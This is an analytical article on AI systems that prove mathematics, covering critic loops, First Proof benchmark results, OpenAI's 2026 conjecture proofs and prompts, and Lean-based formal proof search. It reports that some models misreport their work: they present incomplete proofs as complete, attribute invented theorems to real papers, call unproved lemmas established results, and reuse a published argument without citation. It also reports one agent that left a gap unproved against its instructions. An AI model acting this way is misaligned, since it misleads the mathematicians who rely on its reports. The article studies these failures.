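On Problem 10, critics that had followed the earlier rounds accepted a draft seven times, and the fresh critic rejected it each time in the final review. The referees later agreed that the proof was incomplete. This is one of the clearest examples of a fresh instance catching what a continuing conversation missed. But each rejection led to another attempt, which gave an incomplete proof another chance to pass. If a fresh critic had an independent 20 percent chance of passing such a draft each time, the chance of at least one pass in seven reviews would be 79 percent.

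A wrong proof for Problem 8 passed the checks. The problem concerns matroids, which are abstract versions of the idea of independence in geometry. The proof depended on a claim that it presented as known, but one of the two sources it cited proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

Schmitt and colleagues later gave this answer to GPT-5.5 Pro to find out why the critic had accepted it. The model partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It recommended major revisions after reading the human solution, and after reading the referees' reports it agreed that the central claim had no proof. It misjudged how serious the gap was until it had a correct solution to compare with, which a person checking an open conjecture doesn't have. So when a report calls a gap minor,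 it is worth asking a new instance to prove the missing claim in full.

Problem 3 had the opposite outcome, with the critic rejecting every draft and the referees passing the final answer. The problem involves coins that each land heads with probability p and have weights that add up to 1. The question is for which p the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p. This fails, for example, with three equal weights and p = 0.4, because at least two coins must land heads, which happens with probability only 0.352.

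ProofCouncil ruled out every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and proved that the inequality holds for several families of smaller values. The contributors had proved the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and suspected covering the whole range up to 1/3 would be very hard. Neither answer settles every value of p. The critic's instructions allowed it to approve only a complete solution, so its rejections may reflect a stricter standard for an answer rather than a mathematical mistake.

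Schmitt and colleagues list Problems 3 and 8 as the critic's two notable failures. If it judged the other seven answers correctly, then of all nine it accepted six, five of them correct, and rejected three, one of which was good enough for the referees. Five out of six is a higher share than in the audits of Aletheia, but the sample is very small and the problems had known solutions.

ProofCouncil also attempted 30 problems from researchers' own work, at an average recorded cost of about $213 each. Of the 21 answers the researchers had reviewed, five were complete solutions, two were promising but not fully verified, eight made useful partial progress, and four had no apparent errors but achieved little. The remaining two solved easier versions of the problems. The critic works from the same problem statement as the author, so it is unlikely to notice when both have misunderstood it. No reviewer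 found a false proof among the answers that claimed to solve the stated problem. The team adjusted the prompts and fixed bugs between runs, so the results do not come from one fixed system.

The same tests led to progress on Erdős Problem 539. The problem asks how few different values a/gcd(a, b) can take when a and b range over a set of n positive integers, with a = b allowed. For {2, 3, 6}, the values are 1, 2 and 3. Published bounds put the growth of the minimum between n^(1/2) and n^(2/3). ProofCouncil found a construction that lowers the upper exponent to 1/2, apart from a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n. Human experts verified the proof, and a Lean version covers the conclusion about the exponent. The exact rate of growth remains open.

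### Errors that survived the loops

Referees repeatedly found that AI answers proved routine facts in great detail but covered the hardest step too briefly. The UCLA harness's answer to Problem 9, for instance, explained that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. In the one-shot answer to Problem 8, the crucial argument was a vague paragraph that appealed to standard methods and cited irrelevant works. A long proof can therefore look careful even if it leaves out the part that most needs checking.

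On Problem 3, the UCLA harness repeated its base model's error. Its answer and the one-shot answer relied on a similar pair of lemmas, and both attributed them to published work that did not contain them. One lemma compared weighted coins with equally weighted ones, and the other estimated how often equally weighted coins reach their average. The referees found a counterexample to the UCLA version of the comparison lemma, while a slightly weaker form of the one-shot version would settle an open conjecture. The UCLA run on this problem cost $637, compared with $16 for the one-shot run.

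The one-shot answer to Problem 5 made a subtler error by treating a theorem that holds almost everywhere, meaning outside a set of probability zero, as if it held everywhere. That difference was the problem's main difficulty. The referees noted that a person outside the field would have trouble locating this error.

Citation problems were common even in answers that passed. Referees reported missing or incorrect references in six of ProofCouncil's nine answers and at least eight of the ten one-shot answers. Problem 2, contributed by Richard Schwartz, was a variation on his theorem about paper Möbius bands. ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness both followed his published argument closely, down to the labels B, T, D and H, without citing the paper. Abouzaid and colleagues write that such copying by a human would have led to a charge of plagiarism. ProofCouncil's critic was instructed to check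 citations on the web, but it could still miss a source the author had left out.

None of the systems made substantial progress on Problem 4. The problem is to prove that if a map from one four-dimensional box to another never increases the area of a surface, there are limits on how the boxes' side lengths can compare. Larry Guth, who contributed it, had needed about two weeks, spending a third of his working time on it.

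The four systems failed in different ways. The one-shot run quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to a real paper by Guth, which contains no such theorem. Momus began with two false inequalities. Multiplying all the side lengths by c multiplies one side of each inequality by c⁴ and the other by c⁵, so neither can hold for boxes of every size. The UCLA harness proved a weaker statement. ProofCouncil spent $951, more than on any other problem, and reduced the task to a complicated inequality that it did not justify, but it clearly stated that it had not finished the proof.

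That admission is useful because the reader does not have to find the gap. The prompts may have contributed to it as much as the loop did. ProofCouncil's author was instructed to list any remaining gaps at the end of its answer. The one-shot prompt included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved", which may have encouraged the model to present an incomplete argument as finished.

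Experts needed a great deal of time to judge the answers, even with a correct solution available. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences quotes Abouzaid as saying that a main finding of the June test was "how hard it is to check these solutions". A self-checking loop reduces this work only if it rejects most of the wrong proofs before people read them.

### Checking each step separately

Sun tried to catch unsupported claims with a checker that tracks the status of every step in a proof. In the earlier comparison on 21 proofs from the February questions, it rejected all 10 wrong proofs and three of the 11 right ones, and its procedure helps explain both results.

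Each step starts as "open" and becomes "verified" once the model has written out the missing reasoning and supported every outside result. If a step is too large, the model may divide it into smaller ones.

To mark a step as "flawed", the model must identify a specific fault, such as a false statement or a theorem whose conditions do not hold. It then checks whether the fault is a real error or only an unstated convention of the field. If it is a convention, the step becomes open again. The checker accepts a proof only when it has verified every step. It rejects a proof after confirming a flaw, or after resuming work five times in a row without progress.

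A rejection can therefore mean that the checker found an error or that it could not complete a step. Sun attributes the three rejections of correct proofs to conventions the model did not know, so they are examples of the second case. Someone using this method should ask for the reason behind each rejection. If the checker identifies a specific false statement, that statement needs correcting, but if it could not complete a step, the proof may only need a definition or a reference.

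The strict procedure might have caught ProofCouncil's error on the June matroid problem, because neither cited source proved the necessary claim. But the evidence for the procedure is limited. A simple check of each whole proof also rejected eight of the ten wrong proofs, missing two that presented false specialist claims in a rigorous-looking form. A checker that passes 20 percent of wrong proofs would still reject all ten about 11 percent of the time, if its errors were independent. Measuring the improvement would require a larger set of new proofs.

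### The October results

First Proof (2026) published the results of its third batch on 14 October. The problems had human proofs of up to 12 pages. About 30 reviewers again graded anonymous answers, this time scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Wrong answers could receive negative scores, which gave systems a reason not to submit doubtful answers.

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models that each system used. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports the numbers of passes, counting an answer as passed if its average correctness score was at least 0.5:

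| System | Models | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and Astra, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| One-shot run | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and the one-shot run cost $36. The harness again passed more problems, but it also had access to a stronger version of the model and to models from other companies. *From Solvers to Research* warns that these scores do not isolate the effect of a harness. It also warns against combining them with the June results, because both the problems and the grading changed.

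Adding a harness does not guarantee an improvement. MerLean, which used GPT-6 Astra and another OpenAI model, passed three fewer problems than a single call to Astra. The cause could be its design, the other model or chance. Humanize, the only system built on an open model, cost about $2,000 and made major errors in every answer.

The First Proof results chart shows that Siege, a harness from Anthropic, left some problems unanswered. Its three passes therefore came from fewer than ten answers, so the total understates how reliable its submitted answers were.

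The ProofCouncil harness also improved citations. Reviewers considered the references adequate in seven of its ten answers, compared with four of ten from the one-shot run. The writing remained weak, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition.

First Proof announced that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in June. In the editorial decisions, the OpenAI model's one-shot run rose from five passes to seven, but ProofCouncil gained three. First Proof may be counting the June problem that ProofCouncil could not answer because of the server errors.

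Some later harness results depend on model graders instead of referees. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran the June problems and reported four passes for a plain model, six for Codex, seven for the Danus harness and ten for Ansatz, their own harness, developed mainly at UCLA. In Ansatz, several workers propose intermediate claims and a fresh verifier decides which ones the others may use. The harness records which claims depend on which, so if it withdraws one, it also removes everything built on it.

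Ansatz's score of ten on the June problems includes a partial answer to the coin problem, and models judged whether the other nine proofs were complete. The score therefore does not establish that Ansatz solved every problem. The human solutions had also been public since June. Jiang and colleagues distinguish these results from validation by experts. Because the score depends on models' approval, it cannot show whether that approval is reliable.

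*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares models with and without a generate-and-verify harness called Rethlas on three other research problems. It reports that GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof of a statement about algebraic groups, while GPT-5.5 in the harness proved it in 44 minutes. On a combinatorics problem, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra gave an incomplete answer, but GPT-5.6 Sol in the harness found a counterexample in just under five hours. GPT-6 Astra needed many rounds of human guidance to prove a number theory conjecture without the harness, but proved it automatically in the harness with a separate verifier.

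In the first two cases, the harness succeeded with a lower setting of the model than the one that had failed without it, so a stronger model does not explain the difference. But three successes do not establish a success rate, and with only one attempt per method, the difference could be due to luck. A better test would fix the model, tools and budget in advance, run both methods several times on the same new problems, and have experts grade every final answer, including those the checker rejected.

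## OpenAI's 2026 proofs: from a written procedure to a single prompt

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks from the 1970s. OpenAI also published the prompt, which describes in English a harness that the model had to run itself. It covers how many agents to use, what to tell them, how to check their work and when to stop. By October, OpenAI was releasing hundreds of results and said that almost all of them came from one agent and one prompt.

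### The conjecture and its proof

A cycle in a graph is a route along the edges that returns to its starting point without passing through any other vertex twice. A cycle double cover is a collection of cycles in which every edge of the graph appears exactly twice. On a cube, the outlines of the six faces form one, because each edge borders two faces. A bridge is an edge whose removal would cut off part of the graph, like the only road to an island. A route that crosses a bridge can return only by crossing it again, so no cycle contains a bridge, and a graph with a bridge has no cycle double cover. The conjecture is that every finite graph without a bridge has one.

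*A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* is three pages long. Earlier theorems reduce the problem to graphs in which exactly three edges meet at each vertex, and they supply a label for every edge. Each label is a string of three binary digits other than 000, and the three labels at a vertex add up to 000 when each column is added without carrying. The model replaced each label with a pair of strings that add up to it in the same way, so 011 might become the pair 100 and 111.

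Suppose that at every vertex, each string appears on either two of the three edges or none. Then the edges whose pairs contain a given string form a set of separate cycles, and every edge belongs to exactly two such sets because its pair contains two strings. Such pairs are easy to choose around a single vertex, but the choices made at the two ends of every edge must match. The proof uses linear algebra to show that matching choices always exist.

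Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, called the model's argument "a very nice proof" that someone could have found in the 1980s, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. He suspects that a person would have tried the natural labelling, seen the linear algebra fail and given up, whereas the model kept trying small variations. The proof is only three pages long, so an expert can read it closely and nobody has to rely on the model's own approval.

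### The prompt, instruction by instruction

OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* begins with definitions and an exact statement of the conjecture. It then lists results that would not count, such as proofs for special kinds of graph, computer checks of graphs up to a fixed size, and reductions to another unproved conjecture. In the manual loop, a person likewise writes out the statement and says what would count as an answer.

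The manual loop opened with "prove or disprove", to avoid encouraging a proof of a false statement. OpenAI instead told the model to assume that a complete proof existed and not to answer that the problem was open. This was probably meant to stop the model from giving up, as Price and Barreto had tried to do by making Erdős problems seem easier. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland says in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that most of the prompt is there to make the model "put in the effort".

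OpenAI allowed up to 64 agents to work at once under a root agent, which started them, compared their results and redirected them. OpenAI let the root agent decide during the search how many agents to assign to each strategy. In the manual loop, a person does the root agent's job, and each new conversation serves as a worker.

Most agents were not to be told which approach was currently favoured, so that they would not all settle on the same attractive but incomplete argument. A person can get the same independence by asking for a proof in a new conversation without pasting in an earlier attempt. This independence is limited, because 64 agents with the same weights may all prefer the same idea even without sharing it.

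The registry of approaches was a partial remedy. The root agent had to group attempts by their mathematical idea, regardless of wording, and move agents to neglected ideas if too many had converged on one. In the manual loop, the person's notes on what each conversation has tried play the same role as the registry. The GPT-5 script for Cohen's conjectures had no such record.

The registry also recorded dead ends. Many attempts on a famous conjecture reduce it to a lemma that is just as hard, which can look like progress. The root agent had to mark such a route as blocked and reopen it only if an agent proposed a genuinely new mechanism. A person makes the same decision when they stop revising a proof and start again. The prompt also had agents wait to share ideas until each approach was developed enough to show its strengths and gaps.

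Other agents had to attack every candidate proof, looking for errors that the prompt named. One was mistaking a closed route that repeats edges for a cycle. Every connected graph has a closed route that uses each edge exactly twice, so a proof with this error would "prove" the conjecture in a few lines, even for graphs with bridges, where it is false. Another error was simplifying a graph in a way that creates a bridge. For example, deleting one edge of a triangle turns the other two into bridges, so an argument that deletes an edge and then applies the conjecture to the rest may fail. The agents also had to look for circular arguments that assume an equivalent form of the conjecture.

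These checks are more specific than the manual loop's request to find the first step that does not follow. They resemble the specialised prompts that Naik and colleagues found more useful than repeating one general prompt. Somebody who knows the subject has to write them, and they cover only the errors that person expected.

The root agent could return only when a complete proof had survived this audit, which corresponds to stopping when the checker finds no errors. But the prompt does not specify how many agents had to approve a proof, whether they had to be fresh instances, or how many candidates they could examine. With many agents writing proofs, even a strict audit may eventually pass a wrong one. Suppose each proof must pass three independent checks, each of which passes 20 percent of wrong proofs. If the agents submit 100 wrong proofs, the probability that at least one passes all three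 checks is 0.55.

The instructions also conflict about what to do after failure. One passage allows the root agent to report its strongest partial result and the exact remaining gap, but a later one forbids partial results and tells the model to keep launching new rounds. A person running the loop can give up, but a model that follows the later passage is not permitted to.

### What OpenAI disclosed about the run

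The run took just under an hour and used 64 subagents in parallel, according to The Decoder. The prompt had required "at least 8 hours" of work before the model considered returning or giving up. Since the model did not follow that instruction, the prompt is weak evidence that the agents followed its other instructions to work independently, keep a registry and audit every candidate.

*A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* credits the proof entirely to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and the write-up to Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither the paper nor the prompt reports how many candidates the adversarial agents rejected, or whether they approved any wrong ones. The successful proof may have been correct in its first draft, in which case the audit would have changed nothing. Without a one-shot run for comparison, readers also cannot tell whether the 64 agents were necessary.

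The audit's named checks all concerned the proof's validity, not credit for its ideas. Bloom traces the central ideas back at least to a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, which OpenAI's paper does not mention. The prompt allowed searches for background and standard theorems but not for a solution to the conjecture. Bloom doubts that the model developed the strategy by itself, since AI systems usually begin by reading all the related papers.

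### August, September and October

The three later announcements differ greatly in how many agents OpenAI used and what it disclosed:

| Month | Result | Agents | Prompting | Reported time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Cycle double cover conjecture | 64 subagents | One long prompt, published | Just under an hour |
| August | Ten results | Not stated | Prompts not published | About $2,000 in total |
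| September | Navier–Stokes problem | About 10,000 | Several rounds, with staff redirecting agents | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean |
| October | 372 sets of results | Almost always one | One prompt; ten prompts published | On average, three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking |

The August results covered subjects from sphere packing to quantum computing and came from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI estimates in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the public price of GPT-5.6 Sol, or about $200 per problem. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took the $2,000 as the price of each problem, but noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* also gives it as the total. People prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which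 then formalised each argument in Lean.

The estimate covers only the tokens for these ten problems. Willison noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), repeated an unconfirmed rumour from a mathematics blog that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems in total, which would be a success rate of 2 percent. If the rumour were true and the failures cost as much as the successes, each result would have cost $10,000 instead of $200.

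The September run was the largest and had the most human direction. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem was whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the agents proved it can, even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. OpenAI assigned separate groups of agents to the versions of the problem that required a proof of smoothness and those that required a breakdown. This avoided the July prompt's assumption that the answer was yes.

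OpenAI staff made several changes during the run. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They switched to a further trained version of the model when one became available. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts, including prompts for the group that found the answer, which had about 10,000 agents working at once.

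The agents working on Navier–Stokes exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, estimated that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems in the effort would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million. GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified the proof in Lean, so accepting it did not depend on other agents failing to find errors.

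OpenAI had started the run after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. The rumours concerned work by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been using Codex for their drafts. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see this work before its release, but says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve the model. The run is therefore uncertain evidence of what a large group of agents can discover without help.

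On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 sets of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that this costs between $100 and $1,000.

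### What "a single prompt" leaves open

Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) gives the company's claim as "almost all". One exception is a 199-page proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. According to Leech and his co-authors, OpenAI says this proof did not come from its standard procedure.

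An answer produced from a single prompt may still have gone through many attempts and checks. The July proof also began with one prompt, which set 64 agents to work. Even a single agent can write a draft, look for errors, discard it and try again before it returns anything. If it can run code, it can also test a formula on examples or compile a step in Lean. Someone who sees only the prompt and the final paper cannot tell how many rounds of drafting and checking took place.

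The October runs were long enough for many rounds of checking. Leech and colleagues estimate that the average result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. A full run of Huang and Yang's olympiad pipeline would use at most about 2 million. One October agent may therefore have done as much writing and checking as an entire harness did in 2025.

When an agent checks a proof within its own reasoning, its failed attempts and earlier arguments are still in its context, unlike in the manual loop. The tests of coding models found that this makes a model more lenient toward its own faulty work. An agent could avoid the problem by sending the finished proof to a fresh instance, if its tools allow that, but it is unclear from the phrase "single agent" whether any of the agents did.

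Only ten of the October proofs came with their prompts. Those ten also came with summaries of the model's reasoning, which Leech and colleagues distinguish from the reasoning itself. A summary can explain how the model reached a proof without listing every objection it considered and dismissed, and one would need that list to judge the model's self-checking.

The single-prompt claim also describes only how the model found a result, not how OpenAI selected it. Someone or something had to separate the 372 published sets from the roughly 3,600 other problems. If another model, a Lean compiler or a mathematician did this, then something outside the agent checked its work after it had finished.

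### Corrections after the release

OpenAI warned that some of the October papers might contain errors. The group of mathematicians that advised it on how to share the work said its role did not mean it endorsed the results. Leech and colleagues report that within four days, OpenAI's own record listed three withdrawn proofs and 14 that had needed repairs. They consider repairs normal in research mathematics.

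In November, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) still counted three retractions. A sign error caused the retractions, and none of the three papers had Lean code. About 45 percent of the 722 papers had some Lean code, but not always for the main result. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For many of the rest, nobody had yet systematically confirmed that the Lean statement matched the one in the paper.

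These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody has published how many of the papers people have read closely enough to find such an error. Three retractions are 0.8 percent of the about 397 papers without Lean code, but that would be the error rate only if readers had carefully checked all of them. If they had checked just 30, the rate would be 10 percent.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote just after the release that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. One of the proofs settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper "impossible to read" without help from AI and its citations often irrelevant. That proof has a Lean certificate, but readers would struggle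 to find a wrong sign in an equally obscure paper that had no certificate.

Papers with and without Lean code may also differ in quality. A wrong proof cannot receive a certificate for its main theorem, so wrong proofs should be more common among the papers without one, and the success of the formalised papers does not reliably show how many of the others are correct. A missing certificate does not mean that a proof is wrong, however, because OpenAI released some formalisations before they were complete.

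An error in one paper can also undermine another. The paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results from the release, both of which Leech and colleagues described as unconfirmed. If either result is wrong, the paper's proof fails, even if every step in the paper itself is sound. Counting the papers as independent tests of the model would then give a misleading error rate, just as counting correlated checks as independent does.

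### The missing failures

Even reading all 722 papers would show only how often the published ones were right. Readers would also need the model's answers to the other problems to judge how reliable the model's own approval is. OpenAI published the number of attempts, which many announcements omit, but not the failed runs.

The 372 published sets don't show how far to trust the model's "no errors found", because that depends on how the runs on the other 3,600 problems ended. If the model reported on nearly all of them that it had no proof, it was good at recognising its own failures, and its approval would deserve considerable trust. If it returned a confident wrong proof for most of them, and people or Lean rejected these afterwards, its approval was nearly worthless.

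Google DeepMind's audit of the Erdős problems avoided this uncertainty by having people grade the answers that Aletheia's checker had approved. OpenAI's October release includes no comparable count of unpublished answers that its model considered correct.

The 372 sets put the published success rate at about 9 percent of the 4,000 problems attempted, but Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims a full solution for only 63 percent of the sets, or about 6 percent of the problems. Another 27 percent of the sets settle special cases. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9 percent with a 45 percent rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. Such rates depend heavily on which problems a company chooses.

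The lack of information extends beyond OpenAI. Epoch AI complains in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* that nobody knows how many people have tried to solve Erdős problems with AI, or which scaffolds and how much computation they used. Bloom remarked after the July proof that companies try many open problems at once and report only the successes.

### Do outside loops disappear or move inside the model?

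The sequence from July to October suggests that better models no longer need an outside loop. OpenAI's First Proof work also suggests this. In February, its staff carried text between an internal model and ChatGPT, but The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that the company later believed a simple prompting strategy could handle such problems. In June, the UCLA harness passed no more First Proof problems than a one-shot run of the same model. Anthropic also removed parts of its coding harness as its models improved.

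However, OpenAI did not run the same model on the same problems with and without a harness. Its October statement links the results to the internal model from September, which had used about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes. The fall from 10,000 agents to one may therefore reflect easier problems more than a better model. The zeta function proof, one of the most important October results, also required something other than the standard procedure. ProofCouncil still outscored a one-shot run in the October First Proof test, though ProofCouncil had access to stronger models.

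Evidence also suggests that checking and revision have moved from the loop into training and into the computation behind a single answer. In 2025, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that its olympiad model "thinks for hours", whereas the company's earlier o1 model thought for seconds, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* reports. Google said that its own olympiad system explored several solutions in parallel before answering and was trained with reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, as quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. DeepSeek's training rewarded the generator for assessing its own proofs accurately. The July prompt is an intermediate case, because people wrote the procedure but the model carried it out.

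This account fits the October results better than the idea that checking has become unnecessary, since three hours of thinking leaves plenty of time to check. But the evidence is indirect. The model could have spent most of that time searching for ideas, and OpenAI has not published the full reasoning that would show how much of it went into finding errors.

The difference matters to a person deciding whether to open a second conversation. If a model has already removed the errors it can recognise, most of the wrong proofs that reach a fresh instance of the same model have flaws the model tends to miss, so a second check adds little, as in the earlier example with subtle flaws. The fresh instance may seem unnecessary because it rarely objects, even when many of the proofs it passes are wrong.

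OpenAI continued to use an outside check after the agents had finished. It had all ten August results and the Navier–Stokes proof formalised in Lean, and it is still adding Lean code to the October papers. The Lean compiler does not share the model's tendency to overlook certain errors, so compiling a proof can provide information that a review by another instance cannot.

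## Loops that end in a formal proof checker

In a loop that ends in Lean, the generator writes its proof as code and Lean makes the final check. Lean is a program that applies fixed rules to confirm that every step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier steps, so persuasive wording cannot affect the outcome. People still have to decide whether the code states the theorem they meant, and most of the remaining risk is in that decision.

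### A theorem in three lines

This is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem six_divides (m : Nat)
    (h2 : 2 ∣ m) (h3 : 3 ∣ m) : 6 ∣ m := by
  omega
```

The first two lines state that if a whole number m is divisible by 2 and by 3, it is divisible by 6. `Nat` stands for the whole numbers from 0 up, the vertical bar means "divides", and `h2` and `h3` are names for the two assumptions. Lean accepts the proof after `by`, which has a single step, `omega`, a built-in procedure for whole-number arithmetic.

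Changing the 6 to 24 produces the faulty step from the session by hand, where the draft treated divisibility by 2 and 3 as enough for divisibility by 24. Now `omega` fails to prove the goal, and Lean's error message lists conditions that a counterexample might satisfy. A model can use this message the way the generator used the reviewer's objection about the number 30. Lean rejects the step every time, whereas a model acting as checker might accept it on another reading.

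Lean also rejects correct mathematics if the code is wrong, so an error message means only that the code has not yet proved the goal. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman, shows a half-written proof that no fraction has a square equal to 2. Lean marks an error on line 14, which cites a library fact to show that the fraction's numerator and denominator share no factor. The claim is true because Lean stores fractions in lowest terms, but the line doesn't prove it in the form the proof needs.

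Lean reduces f in the earlier formula, the share of wrong proofs that pass, to nearly zero, so a false acceptance remains unlikely even after repeated attempts. It may also lower t, the share of correct proofs that pass, because a model can have a sound argument but fail to express it in code.

A model can also leave a step open and return to it later. *The Math Is Haunted*, an introduction to Lean on Dan Abramov's blog overreacted, begins with the theorem 2 = 2 and `sorry` in place of a proof. `sorry` closes any goal without proving it, so the theorem isn't proved until every `sorry` is gone. This lets a model write the outline of a long argument, check that the parts fit together, and then replace each `sorry` with a proof.

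### Dan Abramov and Conway's conjecture

In *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture* (September 2026), Abramov, a self-described "math noob", describes how he directed AI models to a Lean proof of a conjecture that John Conway posed 50 years ago. He began by asking Claude to choose an open problem about surreal numbers, Conway's number system that contains the real numbers and infinitely large ones such as ω.

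Claude chose the refinement conjecture, which is about omnific integers, the whole numbers of that system. The conjecture is that if ab = cd, then there are omnific integers e, f, g and h with a = ef, b = gh, c = eg and d = fh. For ordinary integers, this follows from prime factorisation. For example, 12 × 35 = 20 × 21, with e = 4, f = 3, g = 5 and h = 7. But ω/2, ω/4, ω/8 and so on are all omnific integers, so ω can be halved forever and has no prime factorisation.

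Claude recommended the problem partly because recent work had reduced it to a question about certain infinite series. It also said the problem was the last of Conway's conjectures about his numbers that was still open. Abramov still doesn't know whether that is true, but the proof doesn't depend on it.

Before starting, Abramov asked Claude whether Lean could state the conjecture fairly concisely. He couldn't judge the proof himself, and without a readable statement he would have had no way to persuade anyone else to look at it. Claude said yes, and he took on the project.

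His first attempts were close to one-shot runs, and they failed badly. He asked Claude which papers to provide, converted them to a format it could read easily, and told it to prove the conjecture or find a counterexample. The whole project took a month of his free time and what he calls a "boatload" of tokens.

The finished proof passed the automatic checks of the Palomar registry, which lists formalised proofs. A few people who knew both Lean and the subject then read the formal statement and told Abramov that it seemed correct. The statement takes about a dozen lines, though a reader also has to check the definitions it uses. Because he used Lean, Abramov needed experts to check only the statement and its definitions, whereas Liam Price had to find mathematicians willing to read whole proofs of Erdős problems.

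### Google DeepMind's formal search

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) tested such loops on hundreds of open problems. Their Google DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, has several versions. The basic agent starts from a file containing the formal statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the file, and Lean compiles it after every turn. If compilation fails, Gemini uses the error message to guide its next turn.

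An episode is a series of turns. If the file still contains `sorry` when the episode ends, the model adds a comment about what it has learned, and the next episode starts from that file. Markers show which parts of the file the model may change, and a validator checks that the model hasn't altered the problem unsafely.

The full agent adds a shared database of unfinished proofs and AlphaProof. Ten subagents take drafts from the database and add their own. A cheaper Gemini model compares the drafts for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the search favours those with high ratings. A wrong rating only wastes effort, because a proof still has to pass Lean's check. AlphaProof tries to fill individual gaps in the drafts. It can also prove that a gap's claim is false, much as Momus tested a lemma's negation, except that here the result is certain.

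The researchers ran the full agent on all 353 Erdős problem statements then in a public Lean collection, with up to 3,000 episodes for each. It solved nine statements, or 2.5 percent, at a few hundred dollars per problem. The nine come from seven numbered problems, two of which had two parts each, and two of the nine are variants of the main problem. Two had been open for 56 years.

Aletheia had a similar yield on its 700 Erdős problems, with 13 correct answers to the intended question, or 1.9 percent. But people had to find those 13 among 200 gradable answers that Aletheia's checker had approved. In the formal search, experts only had to confirm that each solved statement matched the original problem. The yields can't be compared fairly because the two sets of problems differ, but the difference in reviewing work follows from the method.

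In Lean, an invented theorem remains a visible gap, so the agent's failed runs could not be mistaken for proofs. In these runs, the agent often moved the whole difficulty into a lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, and left the lemma as `sorry`, even when instructed not to. In other drafts, it described an unproved lemma as an established result, but the researchers found that no such result existed. One-shot answers in the First Proof tests contained the same kind of invented theorem.

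The agent also attempted 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database of number sequences, and proved 44 (9 percent). A Gemini-based agent had translated the conjectures into Lean, so the prover first had to show that each formal definition gave the correct opening terms of its sequence. People then reviewed the 44 results and found that the statements had been translated correctly.

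### How much the full agent added

Tsoukalas and colleagues retried the nine solved Erdős problems with simpler versions of the system. The basic agent, which only alternates between writing and compiling, solved all nine. The full agent was two to five times cheaper than the simpler agents on Problems 125 and 138, but roughly half as cost-efficient on the others.

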